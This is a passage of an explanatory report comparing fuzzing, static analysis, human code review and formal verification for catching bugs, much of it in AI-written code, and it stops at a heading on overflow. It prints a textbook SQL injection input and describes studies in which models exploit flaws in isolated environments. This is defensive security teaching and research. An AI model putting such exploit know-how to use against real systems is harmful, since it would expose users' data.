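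Models can also run much of a fuzzing campaign. In SemiAnalysis' *finding miscompiles for fun not profit*, an engineer used Codex and Claude to fuzz ptxas, NVIDIA's compiler for graphics-chip code, without coverage feedback. In three days they found 40 programs that ptxas mistranslated. A week later the total was about 80, though some of these probably share a cause.

### Bugs that survive years of fuzzing

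GStreamer, the software that many Linux desktops use to play video, had been on OSS-Fuzz for seven years when a GitHub researcher found 29 new vulnerabilities in it. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* explains that GStreamer had only two active fuzzers, which reached about 19% of its code, while OpenSSL has 139 fuzzers.

Fuzzers miss other bugs because triggering them takes inputs that are too large or runs that are too long. The fuzzer AFL caps inputs at 1 megabyte, but an integer overflow in the library libxml2, much like the one in the binary search, needs more than 2 gigabytes. A bug in the PDF library Poppler appears only after a 32-bit counter wraps around to zero, which took 12 hours in a demonstration, while fuzzers often allow each input only 1 to 10 milliseconds.

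A fuzzer can run a faulty line many times and still miss the bug if only a particular value triggers it. In another of GitHub's examples, a web server divides by 4,312 minus a number that the client sends. The fuzzer ran that line 1,910 times without trying 4,312. Standard comparison tracking doesn't help, because the program never compares the number with anything. Some compilers can also track the values used in divisions, which would have helped.

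Most fuzzers record which jumps between pieces of code an input causes, but not the order of the jumps. If a program lets plugins modify shared data, running plugin A before B may leave it in a different state from running B before A. Both runs can produce the same coverage, so the fuzzer may discard the input that was close to triggering a failure. This makes it easy to miss bugs that need a long sequence of steps.

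Ordinary fuzzers can miss concurrency bugs because they vary the input but not the timing. When two threads use the same data, a failure may depend on which thread gets there first. LLVM advises making harnesses as deterministic as possible, since random behaviour makes fuzzing inefficient, but that also steers testers away from these bugs. The Zig version of Bun had a bug of this kind, even though Sumner's team had been fuzzing Bun's functions around the clock. It crashed when the memory manager read a value while another thread was changing it.

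### A long run without a crash

*Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1.12 million fuzzing sessions from 878 OSS-Fuzz projects. Sessions typically run daily for about ten minutes. The first session found a bug in 36% of projects and the second in 20%. The share fell below 5% by the 26th session, then stayed around 2.2%, even after thousands of sessions.

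If fuzzing had a 2.2% chance of finding a new bug in each project every day, it would find at least one in about half the projects over the next month. Some of those bugs would be recently introduced, because developers keep changing the code. Shirai and colleagues cite a study that traced 77% of bugs found by fuzzing to recent changes. A month without a crash is therefore weak evidence that old code is free of bugs, and even weaker evidence for code added last week.

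The 3/n bound doesn't give a failure rate for a coverage-guided fuzzing run that finds no failures either, because the fuzzer builds each input from earlier ones that it chose for the code they reached. A billion inputs may also all have stopped at the same obstacle. In another study that Shirai and colleagues cite, harness design caused 61.7% of the obstacles that kept fuzzers from reaching more code.

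## What does static analysis catch, and what does it miss?

A static analyser never runs the program, so it doesn't need an input that gets past a checksum or an array that fills four gigabytes to find a bug. It approximates what the code would do, and the accuracy of that approximation affects which bugs it misses and which false alarms it raises.

### Types and patterns

Type checking is the most familiar kind of static analysis, because compilers for languages such as Java do it every time they run. The checker gives each expression a type and rejects the program if the types don't fit together. The call `search(a, "3")` won't compile, because the function expects an `int` and "3" is text. But the faulty line in the binary search compiles, because the sum of two `int` values is also an `int`.

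Other tools look for code that matches a known risky pattern. Semgrep, a widely used tool of this kind, applies rules that follow the syntax of the source code, according to *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026). A rule for the binary search bug could match any code that adds two integers and divides the sum by 2. It would find the faulty line but also flag harmless code, such as the average of two exam marks. A rule that looked at only one expression at a time would miss the bug if the programmer stored the sum in a variable before halving it.

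### Tracking untrusted data

Many security flaws involve data that travels from an untrusted source to a dangerous use. Suppose the shop lets visitors look up orders by name:

```python
name = request.args["name"]    # source: a visitor typed this
query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + name + "'"
db.execute(query)              # dangerous use: runs the text as a command
```

A visitor who types `' OR '1'='1` makes the condition true for every row and gets everybody's orders. This attack is called SQL injection. To detect the flaw, an analyser marks `name` as untrusted, marks `query` too because the program builds it from `name`, and warns when a marked value reaches `db.execute`. GitHub's analyser CodeQL can follow such a path through many functions. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) explains that CodeQL turns the source code into a database that includes data-flow graphs,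 then runs queries on it.

The method needs accurate lists of sources, dangerous uses and functions that make data safe. If the shop reads input through its own function and that function isn't listed as a source, the analyser misses the flaw. The analyser may also raise a false alarm on safe code if the shop cleans input with a function that isn't listed.

### A range calculation for the binary search

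The range analysis that ruled out a division by zero in Vojdani's example is a form of abstract interpretation, which computes with summaries instead of exact values. When it meets a loop, the analyser goes through the loop body repeatedly and widens the ranges to include each new result, until they stop growing. These are the first two passes for the binary search, assuming only that a Java array has at most 2,147,483,647 elements:

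| Pass | `low` | `high` | `low + high` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 to 2,147,483,646 | 0 to 2,147,483,646 |
| 2 | 0 to 1,073,741,824 | 0 to 2,147,483,646 | 0 to 3,221,225,470 |

On the first pass, the sum fits in an `int` and the midpoint is at most 1,073,741,823. The search may then set `low` to one more than the midpoint, so `low` has the wider range on the second pass. The sum can then exceed 2,147,483,647, so the analyser warns of an overflow.

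That warning is correct, but the same calculation also produces a false one for the repaired line, `low + (high - low) / 2`. By the third pass, `low` and `high` can each be anything from 0 to 2,147,483,646. Half their difference can be as large as 1,073,741,823, and adding this to the largest `low` gives 3,221,225,469. The program can never reach that number, because when `low` is at its largest, `high` must equal it and the difference is zero. As with the divisor x − y + 1 earlier, the ranges don't record how the variables are related. More precise analysers track such relationships, which takes more time and memory.

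### Why no analyser is always right

No analyser can always finish and always predict correctly whether a program will crash, however much computing power it has. If one existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the analyser on its own code and does the opposite of the prediction. The program would end normally if the analyser predicted a crash, making the prediction a false alarm, and crash if the analyser predicted no crash, making it a miss. Alan Turing used essentially this argument in 1936 to show that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will finish.

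A tool can still be right about most programs, but its makers have to decide whether to allow false alarms or missed bugs. Sound analysers allow only false alarms, while most commercial tools accept missed bugs instead. AcaWiki's summary of *A few billion lines of code later*, a paper about the commercial analyser Coverity, reports that accepting missed bugs was controversial among researchers around 2000 but later became almost standard. Bounded model checking can avoid both kinds of mistake, but only up to a fixed number of loop steps.

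Running several tools together misses fewer vulnerabilities but produces more warnings. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code*, six analysers missed between 47% and 80% of 192 vulnerabilities in real C projects. Combining them lowered this to between 30% and 69%, but flagged 15 percentage points more functions. *How Often Do Single-Statement Bugs Occur?* (2019) reports an extreme case, in which the Java tool SpotBugs, set to report everything, located about 12% of one-statement bugs and produced more than 200 million warnings.

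### Real Java bugs and early Copilot code

For *How Many of All Bugs Do We Find?* (2018), Andrew Habib and Michael Pradel ran SpotBugs, Google's Error Prone and Facebook's Infer on 594 real bugs from 15 Java projects. Earlier research had counted a bug as found if a tool flagged any line that the fix later changed, which gave detection rates of 50% to 95%. But one of the tools in that research flagged up to 57% of all lines, so many of the matches were coincidental. In one of Habib and Pradel's examples, a multiplication function mishandled some numbers, but the warning on the line changed by the fix was about a missing `@Override` annotation.

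The researchers therefore read the 153 matching warnings, out of 5,247, to see whether each described the bug. They found that the three tools together had caught 27 of the 594 bugs, or 4.5%. The other warnings weren't necessarily false, since they may have pointed to different problems. The study also included only bugs that had entered the project's history, so the figure leaves out any that programmers had caught earlier with such tools. Of the 20 missed bugs the researchers examined, 14 were specific to the application, such as a special case that the programmer had forgotten.

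Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021), in *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, used static analysis to measure how often AI-written code was vulnerable, rather than to evaluate the analyser. They gave GitHub Copilot, then a new code-completion assistant, 89 unfinished programs in which an obvious completion could introduce a security flaw. About 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable. That rate applies to prompts chosen for their risk and to a model that is now long out of date.

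The researchers checked most of the code with CodeQL but had to assess the rest by hand. In the main experiment, which covered 18 types of weakness, they assessed 14 of the 54 scenarios by hand, including all those about missing login checks. They left out missing permission checks because they considered these a fault of a program's architecture that code snippets wouldn't show.

### Detection rates on AI-written code

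Many later studies have relied on static tools to judge the security of AI-written code. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) tested that practice by checking 1,080 Python programs from GPT-4o by hand. Each task targeted one type of weakness, and 39% of the programs had the weakness their task targeted.

| Tool | Detection rate | Warnings that were false alarms |
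|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 34% | 33% |
| Semgrep | 54% | 48% |
| Both tools agreeing | 30% | 24% |

Semgrep classified 60% of the programs as secure, and 61% actually were. It missed about 200 insecure programs and wrongly flagged about 200 secure ones, so the errors cancelled out in the total. A researcher could have used Semgrep to estimate the share of insecure code accurately, even though it misclassified more than a third of the programs.

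Running an attack gives stronger evidence than reading the code. In *Beyond Static Guarantees*, Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026) started with 1,355 Python files from three security datasets. Semgrep and Bandit, a security checker for Python, found nothing in 654 of them. GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, then looked for flaws in those files and tried to exploit each one it found in an isolated environment. It succeeded in 83 of the 654 files, or 12.7%.

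The share of flawed files could be higher, because the model attacked only the flaws it had proposed. The rate for ordinary code is probably lower, though, since 106 of the 120 confirmed flaws came from a dataset of adversarial scenarios. The model also judged its own attacks. It confirmed all 15 cases of one type of weak random number generator, where the attack often shows only that the program uses an ordinary generator instead of a cryptographic one.

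The static tools did far worse in *Broken by Default* (2026). The study used a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a formula, to find values that would trigger flaws in the code. Six static tools together missed 97.8% of the flaws for which the solver found such values. The researchers ran the code for seven of these flaws and got memory errors from six. But they chose the seven themselves, so this doesn't establish how many of the other thousand or so would fail in practice.

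At the other extreme, *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (Tal, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the analyser Snyk Code found 89 of 108 vulnerabilities (82%) in 20 web applications. The researchers all work for Snyk, the security company that makes the analyser, so this is a vendor's claim about its own product. They verified a working exploit for every vulnerability and published the data. But they also chose the vulnerabilities, and used AI models to seed some of them. Each one involved attacker-controlled data reaching a dangerous operation, which data-flow tracking is designed to detect. The gap between 2% and 82% probably has more to do with the sets of flaws than with the tools.

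Few studies cover code from recent models. Andročec (2026), in *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security*, had Claude Opus 4.8 write twelve small web applications and confirmed 75 security problems, most of them minor configuration issues. Static tools helped find 38 of them. The most serious problem was a secret key written into the code, which let an attacker forge login tokens and take over accounts. Manual testing confirmed that attack, which none of the automated scanners had demonstrated.

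### Adding a language model

Language models can do some of an analyser's work. *CERBERUS* (Dhulipala, Rong and Nguyen, 2025) describes a system that imitates a coverage-guided fuzzer without running any code. GPT-3.5 generates inputs, and GPT-4o predicts which lines each input would reach and whether it would cause an error. Once the predicted coverage stops growing, GPT-3.5 concentrates on inputs likely to cause errors.

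| Code | Errors detected | Predictions that were false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Complete Java programs | 56% | 28% |
| Incomplete Java snippets | 41% | 42% |
| Python, complete and incomplete | 80% | 26% |

The Python result is less impressive than it looks, because half of the 100 snippets had a syntax error or a missing import, which are easy to spot. Still, the structure helped. When the researchers simply asked GPT-4o to list the errors in complete Java programs, it detected 31% of them, and 68% of its predictions were false alarms. In one example, GPT-4 wrongly reported that a loop would read past the end of an array when `n` was 5 and `k` was 6. The loop runs only while `k + i < n`, so it never starts with those values.

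These are old models, and newer ones do much better. In the Snyk study, Claude Code's security review with Opus 5 found 85 of the 108 vulnerabilities, four fewer than Snyk Code, a difference that could easily be chance. A reported location counted as a match only if it was within two lines of the correct one. Relaxing this to ten lines gave one of OpenAI's configurations 37 more matches and Snyk Code none. Snyk Code scanned all the applications in 8 minutes, while the comparable AI configurations took 2.4 to 8.9 hours.

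Together, Snyk Code and Claude found 101 of the vulnerabilities. When Opus 5, at a lower effort setting, had to run Snyk Code and received its findings, its final reports matched only 80 vulnerabilities, 9 fewer than Snyk Code alone. Opus 5 must have dropped some correct findings or reported them in the wrong place. Claude Code's review instructions may be part of the reason, since they exclude or restrict three types of vulnerability.

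Other systems use models mainly to remove false alarms. *QASecClaw* (2026) has agents examine Semgrep's warnings and suppress the ones they judge false. This can save reviewers time, but the filter can't recover a bug that Semgrep missed, and it may discard a warning about a real bug. *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (2026) instead refines CodeQL's queries to account for the recurring causes of false alarms, so that the tool stops raising those alarms.

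### Missing permission checks

Suppose the shop repairs its SQL injection and adds a page that shows a single order:

```python
@app.get("/orders/<int:order_id>")
@login_required
def show_order(order_id):
    return db.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = ?", (order_id,))
```

The order page requires a login, and the question mark in its database query is a placeholder that keeps the visitor's input separate from the command. But a customer who changes the order number in the address from 1041 to 1042 sees somebody else's order, because the code doesn't check that the order belongs to the customer. Nothing in the code implies that this check is needed, and the same function would be correct if it showed products. A static rule can't distinguish the two cases unless somebody has specified that orders are private.

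*Discovery or Memorization?* (2026) describes a real flaw in Graylog, a log management program, that let an ordinary user create an access token as the administrator. Creating a token is a legitimate operation, and the only thing wrong was who created it for whom. In *Cross-Cutting Security Analysis of LLM-Generated Code via Metamorphic Testing* (2026), four static tools caught none of the login bypasses that the researchers' own rules detected in AI-written code. Pourleyli and colleagues confirmed six cases of missing permission checks by carrying out attacks. Neither of their static tools had reported this kind of flaw in any of the 1,355 files.

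Such flaws are common in AI-built software. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) found 1,186 vulnerabilities in 200 publicly deployed applications that AI agents had written almost entirely. Much of the risk came from injection, authentication failures and broken access control, which includes missing permission checks. A language model may find missing checks because it can guess from names and context that orders are private. In the Snyk study, the vulnerabilities that Claude found and Snyk Code missed included permission flaws.

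People can also write down the missing rules. *Anota* (2025) has them annotate the code with what it is meant to allow, then monitors the running program for violations. Static tools could use such rules too. *Can Static Analysis Tools Find More Defects?* (It Will Never Work in Theory, 2023) describes research by Sahar Mehrpour and Thomas LaToza, who turned problems that reviewers had already found in code into rules and estimated that static analysis might detect up to three quarters of all bugs.

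## How often do human reviewers miss errors?

A human reviewer may know that orders are private even if nobody has written the rule down, but still has to notice that a patch doesn't check who is requesting them. Review tools show the changed lines, some surrounding code, and the author's description, from which the reviewer has to work out what the change is for.

Suppose an AI agent submits this patch to the shop, with a plus sign marking each new line:

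```diff
+def add_to_cart(cart, product, quantity):
+    """Add a product to the cart and update the total."""
+    cart.items.append((product, quantity))
+    cart.total += product.price * quantity
```

A customer who orders −1 of a $40 product takes $40 off the bill, even though the names are clear, the comment is accurate, and every line does what it appears to do. The bug is a missing check, so the reviewer won't find it by looking for a faulty line. They have to think about which quantities a customer could enter and whether code outside the patch already rejects negative ones.

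### Seeded security flaws

In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) tested how often reviewers notice a missing input validation check. They gave a Java patch of about 140 lines for managing employees' vacations to 146 people, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional experience. The participants worked online with no stated time limit.

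For 80 participants, the patch had an SQL injection flaw. For the other 66, it accepted a number without checking its range, so a user could gain by entering a negative value. The researchers didn't mention security until after the first review. They then told everyone that the patch had a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let those who had missed it look again.

| Flaw | Found in first review | Found after the warning | Never found |
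|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 52 of 80 (65%) | 13 | 15 (19%) |
| Negative numbers | 14 of 66 (21%) | 7 | 45 (68%) |

Both flaws come from unchecked input, but SQL injection is a textbook attack with a recognizable pattern. The paper describes it as seven times more likely to be found, but that figure is an odds ratio. By percentage, reviewers were about three times as likely to find it as the other flaw.

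The patch also had an ordinary bug in a corner case, which 52% of participants found. Those who found it weren't significantly more likely to find the security flaw, so carelessness probably doesn't fully explain the misses. Some participants who missed the negative numbers said they had mistaken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability.

With a detection rate of 21%, an approval is weak evidence that a patch is correct. If one patch in ten wrongly accepted negative numbers, and reviewers caught 21% of those and approved everything else, about 8% of the approved patches would still have the flaw. Five reviewers would together catch 69% of the flawed patches if their mistakes were independent. But two thirds of the participants never found this flaw even after a warning, so a second reviewer may well miss it for the same reason as the first.

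Reviewers also miss many problems unrelated to security. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 developers reviewed Java and Python programs of 75 to 528 lines. The researchers had inserted 48 problems into 12 programs. Some were logic bugs, but most were maintainability problems such as duplicated code. Without AI help, reviewers found a median of half the problems in a program and took a median of 37 minutes.

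### Looking for style instead of function

Reviewers may miss these errors because they concentrate on how the code is written and think less about what it does. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested a related idea by changing only the reviewers' instructions. They had 150 participants review a 160-line Java patch for registering users. When a database error occurred, the patch wrote the user's password to a log file in plain text. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, which attackers have long been able to break.

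Of the 33 participants who had no special instructions, one (3%) found the logged password and seven (21%) noticed the problem with MD5. Among another 41 who learned that the researchers were interested in security, 46% found the logged password and 61% noticed the MD5 problem.

Participants without the instruction often said they missed the logged password because they were focused on something else. One had been "optimizing for code structure/readability/architecture instead of security". Attention doesn't explain all the misses, since more than half of those who were looking for security problems still missed the logged password, and those who missed MD5 mostly said they lacked the knowledge.

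This experiment compares a security review with a general one, so it doesn't show that reviewers neglect ordinary bugs. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* cites an analysis in which 77% of the problems reviewers found concerned maintainability and 23% function. Reviewers may look for style first, or code may have more style problems than bugs by the time it reaches review, especially if tests have already removed some of the bugs.

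### Trust in AI-written code

Another explanation is that reviewers trust AI-written code too readily because it reads well or because they think highly of the model. The main experiments from 2025 and 2026 mostly test whether an AI label changes reviewers' behaviour, and don't measure how many bugs people miss in AI-written code.

In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 Microsoft engineers review the same four pieces of code, three of which contained seeded bugs. Each piece came with a note saying whether its author had used AI and a job title showing whether the author was junior or senior. The note about AI had no detectable effect on the engineers' ratings of the code or its author, or on how many comments they wrote. But engineers rated identical code as worse, less readable and less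 secure when the author was junior.

Almost all participants (98%) themselves used AI to write code, which may be why they didn't react to the note. The researchers also couldn't tell how many participants had noticed it. They measured ratings and comments instead of the share of seeded bugs found. Some participants left no comments even on code with seeded bugs, so partway through the study the researchers began requiring at least one comment.

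Butler and colleagues cite earlier work that found suspicion of AI rather than excessive trust. At a large Chinese technology company, reviewers rated engineers who used AI as 9% less competent, and the effect came from reviewers who hadn't adopted AI themselves. In another experiment, engineers rejected patches more often when they were labeled as machine-written.

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners from 20 organizations. Each participant reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines, with up to ten minutes per file. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated. Participants looked at the same passage for longer when it had the label, by as much as 60% for one 25-line function.

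However, the length of their eye movements between resting points didn't change, which the researchers interpret as equally thorough reading. Some participants trusted AI with logic, so they checked its code mainly for style, while others expected logical errors and looked for those. The files contained seeded faults, but the researchers chose not to measure whether participants found them.

The closest evidence on missed bugs in AI-written code comes from an older paper, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), which compared OpenAI models trained to criticize code with contractors paid to review it. On code containing mistakes that language models had made naturally, the models caught more bugs than the contractors. The models also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data rated "flawless", although most of that data wasn't code.

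Studies of students don't fill this gap. Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, gave 917 students AI-written code with seeded bugs but also showed them the failing tests, so the study measured how people repair a bug they know about, not whether they would notice it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (October 2026) still called for controlled studies of how fatigue and misplaced trust affect reviewers of AI-written patches.

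So there is little evidence that an AI label makes reviewers less careful. None of these experiments varied how fluent the code was, so they don't show whether people miss more bugs in fluent code. They also measured behaviour over a short time, and trust may grow with experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed patches by AI agents, with 11,429 reviews in total. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines.

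Approval rates for human-written patches in the same projects fell over the same period, and the AI patches didn't get smaller. The paper suggests that reviewers were approving out of habit. But patch size is a crude measure of difficulty, and the reviewers may have had good reason to trust agents whose work they knew. An approval rate alone can't distinguish habit from justified trust.

### Twice as many patches per reviewer

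A growing workload could also make reviewers less attentive. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the patches merged per engineer. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44 patches a month, up from 21, and the company attributed about 90% of patches to AI.

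The number of patches had tripled while the number of reviewers had grown by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many patches to handle.

| Share of patches with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

The number of patches tripled, so based on these shares, the number with no human review rose about ninefold and the number without a written human comment rose about fourfold. The median reviewer still commented on about three patches a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment.

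When people did review AI-written patches, they didn't rush. After adjusting for size, these patches received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merging than other patches by the same author in the same month. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) similarly found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of feedback on AI-written code than on human-written code.

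Open-source projects vary more. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined repositories for AI research and development, where another person reviewed about 80% of patches with no detected AI use. The rate for AI-written patches was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few very active contributors accounted for it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most patches written by a person and an AI together were closed without an explicit review. Among these patches, those from people with little previous involvement in the code went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members.

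These studies show that many patches now receive less human attention, but they don't measure how many bugs reviewers missed as a result. In the 2022 experiment by Braz and colleagues, participants who spent longer on the review were more likely to find the logged password. This is consistent with time pressure causing reviewers to miss errors, though more careful participants may simply have taken longer.

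### Why reverts are a weak measure

The company that He and colleagues studied doubled its output per developer, while the share of patches that reverted an earlier one fell slightly. The researchers interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they say they can't rule out problems that take longer to appear.

A developer reverts a patch only after noticing a problem, tracing it to that patch and deciding to remove all of it. If a customer exploited the shop's negative quantities, a programmer would probably add a one-line check and keep the rest. The overflow in Java's binary search went unreported for about nine years, and during that time anyone using reverts to measure errors would have counted that code as correct.

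Rapid growth can also lower the revert rate without any improvement in the code. Suppose developers revert 2% of patches, always a month after merging them. If they merge 1,000 patches in May and 2,000 in June, they will revert 20 patches in June, equal to 1% of the number merged that month.

Bug fixes may be more informative, but they are also ambiguous. He and colleagues estimate that AI use increased bug-fix patches per developer 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for patches overall. Without access to the company's bug tracker, they couldn't tell whether the additional fixes were for old bugs or for new ones in AI-written code.

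They also found that in the two weeks after an AI-written patch was merged, authors were no more likely to submit a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. But this comparison leaves out fixes by other people and bugs found after those two weeks.

### Errors that need outside knowledge

Human review is still useful for errors that aren't apparent from the code. A reviewer who knows the shop offers free shipping on orders of $50 or more can see that `total > 50` is wrong, even if the code passes every test. Similarly, seven participants in the eye-tracking study checked the code against the AI's prompt. This can catch cases where the model misread the prompt, but not mistakes in the prompt itself.

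*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) illustrates the difference with planted bugs in short Python functions. Claude found all five textbook bugs, such as an off-by-one error in page numbering, on every run. A second set of bugs broke professional conventions that a reader couldn't infer from the code. In one, an aircraft was due for maintenance only when it had reached its limits on both flying hours and flight cycles, although either should have been enough.

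In a test of four models on bugs that depended on such conventions, detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, varying with the model and how obscure the convention was. An aviation engineer could recognize the maintenance error immediately, but a programmer who didn't know the rule might well approve it. The test used only a handful of functions and no human reviewers, so it doesn't show how often people with the right knowledge would catch these bugs.

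People also use review to find out what the author was trying to do. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, more than 95% of AI agents' comments suggested improvements or pointed out defects. Human reviewers' feedback also covered understanding the code, testing and sharing knowledge. A question such as "Can a customer return an item through this function?" may reveal a misunderstanding even if the reviewer doesn't know the answer.

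But reviewers' judgments vary. The maintainers in METR's study accepted only 68% of the human patches that their own projects had already merged. This result and the effect of job titles at Microsoft are reasons not to rely on one person's verdict.

### Checklists and smaller patches

A checklist might prompt reviewers to consider what is missing. In the 2022 experiment by Braz and colleagues, two groups received a checklist as well as the security instruction. One checklist had 22 items from a popular security guide, and the other had seven items chosen for this patch. Both included items that pointed to the two flaws.

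| Group | Found the logged password | Noticed MD5 |
|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 3% | 21% |
| Security instruction | 46% | 61% |
| Instruction and 22-item checklist | 46% | 57% |
| Instruction and 7-item checklist | 46% | 68% |

Neither checklist made a significant difference beyond the instruction to look for security problems. The researchers measured only whether participants found the two flaws, so the results don't show whether the instruction or the checklists also led to more false alarms. In one older study they cite, undergraduates with a checklist found more problems and raised half as many false alarms. Others found no significant benefit from checklists.

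There is less evidence on whether smaller patches help reviewers catch bugs, and none of the seeded-bug experiments here varied patch size while keeping the bugs the same. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites large studies in which bigger changes received a lower proportion of useful comments. In the paper's own tests, AI reviewers also caught fewer bugs in larger and more varied patches.

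Smaller patches are therefore a sensible precaution, but splitting a change can also let errors through. If one patch adds the shop's order form and another adds the function that updates the cart, each reviewer may assume that the other patch rejects negative quantities. At the company that doubled its output, the median patch size rose from 35 to 61 lines.

### AI review comments

AI reviewers can add comments before or during a human review. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* tested this with GPT-4, whose reviews named an average of 42% of the seeded problems. The combined human and AI reviews caught a median of 50%, the same as human reviews without AI. They would have caught about 71% if people had found half of the problems GPT-4 missed.

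Reviewers kept 89% of GPT-4's points. However, they concentrated on the code those points covered and found few of the problems GPT-4 had missed. GPT-4 missed, for example, that a function converted numbers to hexadecimal with base 8 instead of 16. The extra comments were mostly about minor issues. The median review took 42 minutes with AI and 37 without, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

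Another group received comments that identified every seeded problem and were presented as AI-written. These reviewers usually kept all the comments but didn't save time, since they still had to read and check each one. A better AI reviewer could therefore help a team catch more bugs even if the human reviewer added little. The paper recommends that people review the code themselves before seeing the AI's comments.

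People can still help remove false alarms. McAleese and colleagues found that contractors working with an AI critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer bugs that didn't exist.

Today's AI reviewers are much better than GPT-4. Yang and colleagues collected 1,000 bugs from open-source projects, each paired with the patch that introduced it. The best reviewer, using Claude Opus 5, identified 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before merging. It also identified 64.2% of those that people found only after merging, which suggests that AI can catch many of the bugs that get past human review. Performance fell sharply on a company's private code, where finding a bug more often required knowledge of the project.

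These figures can't show whether AI or people are better reviewers, because people had, by definition, found every bug in the first group before merging and none in the second. The benchmark also checks only whether one of an AI's top five comments describes the known bug, so it doesn't measure false alarms.

*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) cites earlier research in which developers left about 60% to 70% of AI comments unresolved. Some of those comments may have been correct but unimportant, so this isn't a false-alarm rate. In the survey *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), the most frequent problem was incomplete AI comments, which 54% of developers said they encountered at least half the time. Such gaps matter more if human reviewers look mainly where the AI has already commented.

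AI suggestions can also give reviewers more to check. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomized trial of a tool that turned reviewers' comments into suggested patches. Reviewers spent 5.5% longer looking at each change because they felt responsible for also checking the AI's patch. When the team showed the suggestion to the code's author and collapsed it by default for the reviewer, the slowdown disappeared.

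## What does formal verification prove, and what does it now cost?

A formal proof is an argument that a computer can check step by step, whereas a reviewer's approval of a patch is an opinion that others can check only by repeating the review. The proof covers every input that the specification allows, including arrays too long to test. But somebody first has to write the specification in logic.

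### A contract for the binary search

Programmers usually write such a specification as a contract. The precondition is what the caller must ensure before calling the function, and the postcondition is what the function promises in return. For the binary search, the caller must supply a sorted array. The function promises that a result of 0 or more is a position holding the target, and that a negative result means the target isn't there. This is the search with its contract in Dafny:

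```dafny
method Search(a: array<int>, target: int) returns (r: int)
  requires forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < a.Length ==> a[i] <= a[j]
  ensures r >= 0 ==> r < a.Length && a[r] == target
  ensures r < 0 ==> forall i :: 0 <= i < a.Length ==> a[i] != target
{
  var low, high := 0, a.Length - 1;
  while low <= high
    invariant 0 <= low <= a.Length && -1 <= high < a.Length
    invariant forall i :: 0 <= i < low ==> a[i] < target
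    invariant forall i :: high < i < a.Length ==> a[i] > target
  {
    var mid := (low + high) / 2;
    if a[mid] == target { return mid; }
    if a[mid] < target { low := mid + 1; }
    else { high := mid - 1; }
  }
  return -1;
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition, and the two `ensures` lines are the postcondition. The arrow `==>` means "implies". Like the earlier property test, the contract accepts any position that holds the target.

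The `invariant` lines give the loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop's first step and remains true after each one. The programmer supplies it because a proof can't follow the loop step by step when the number of steps depends on the array. Here the invariant is that everything to the left of `low` is smaller than the target and everything to the right of `high` is larger, so if the target is in the array, it must be in the part still being searched.

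### From code to logical conditions

Dafny combines the code, contract and invariant into a set of logical conditions. If they all hold, the program meets its contract. For the binary search, they amount to these:

- The invariant is true at the start. `low` is 0 and `high` is the last position, so there are no elements on either side.
- Each step keeps the invariant true. If the middle element is smaller than the target, everything to its left is too, because the array is sorted, so the search can move `low` past it.
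- If the loop ends without finding the target, the target is absent. `low` is then greater than `high`, so every position is to the left of `low` or to the right of `high`.
- `mid` is always a valid position in the array.
- The loop ends. The difference `high - low` shrinks at every step, and the loop stops once it is negative.

Dafny passes these conditions to a solver, which looks for values that make the assumptions true and the conclusion false. For the fourth condition, with n elements in the array, it has to refute or confirm this statement:

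0 ≤ low ≤ high < n ⟹ 0 ≤ (low + high) / 2 < n

The midpoint of two numbers always lies between them, so the condition has no counterexample. The solver proves this without running the search on any array.

Sometimes the solver fails to prove a true condition, and the programmer has to add hints, such as invariants. "dafny-annotator: AI-Assisted Verification of Dafny Programs" notes that writing these annotations takes a knowledge of logic that most developers don't have. It proposes a tool in which a language model suggests annotations and the verifier checks whether they work.

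### The overflow again

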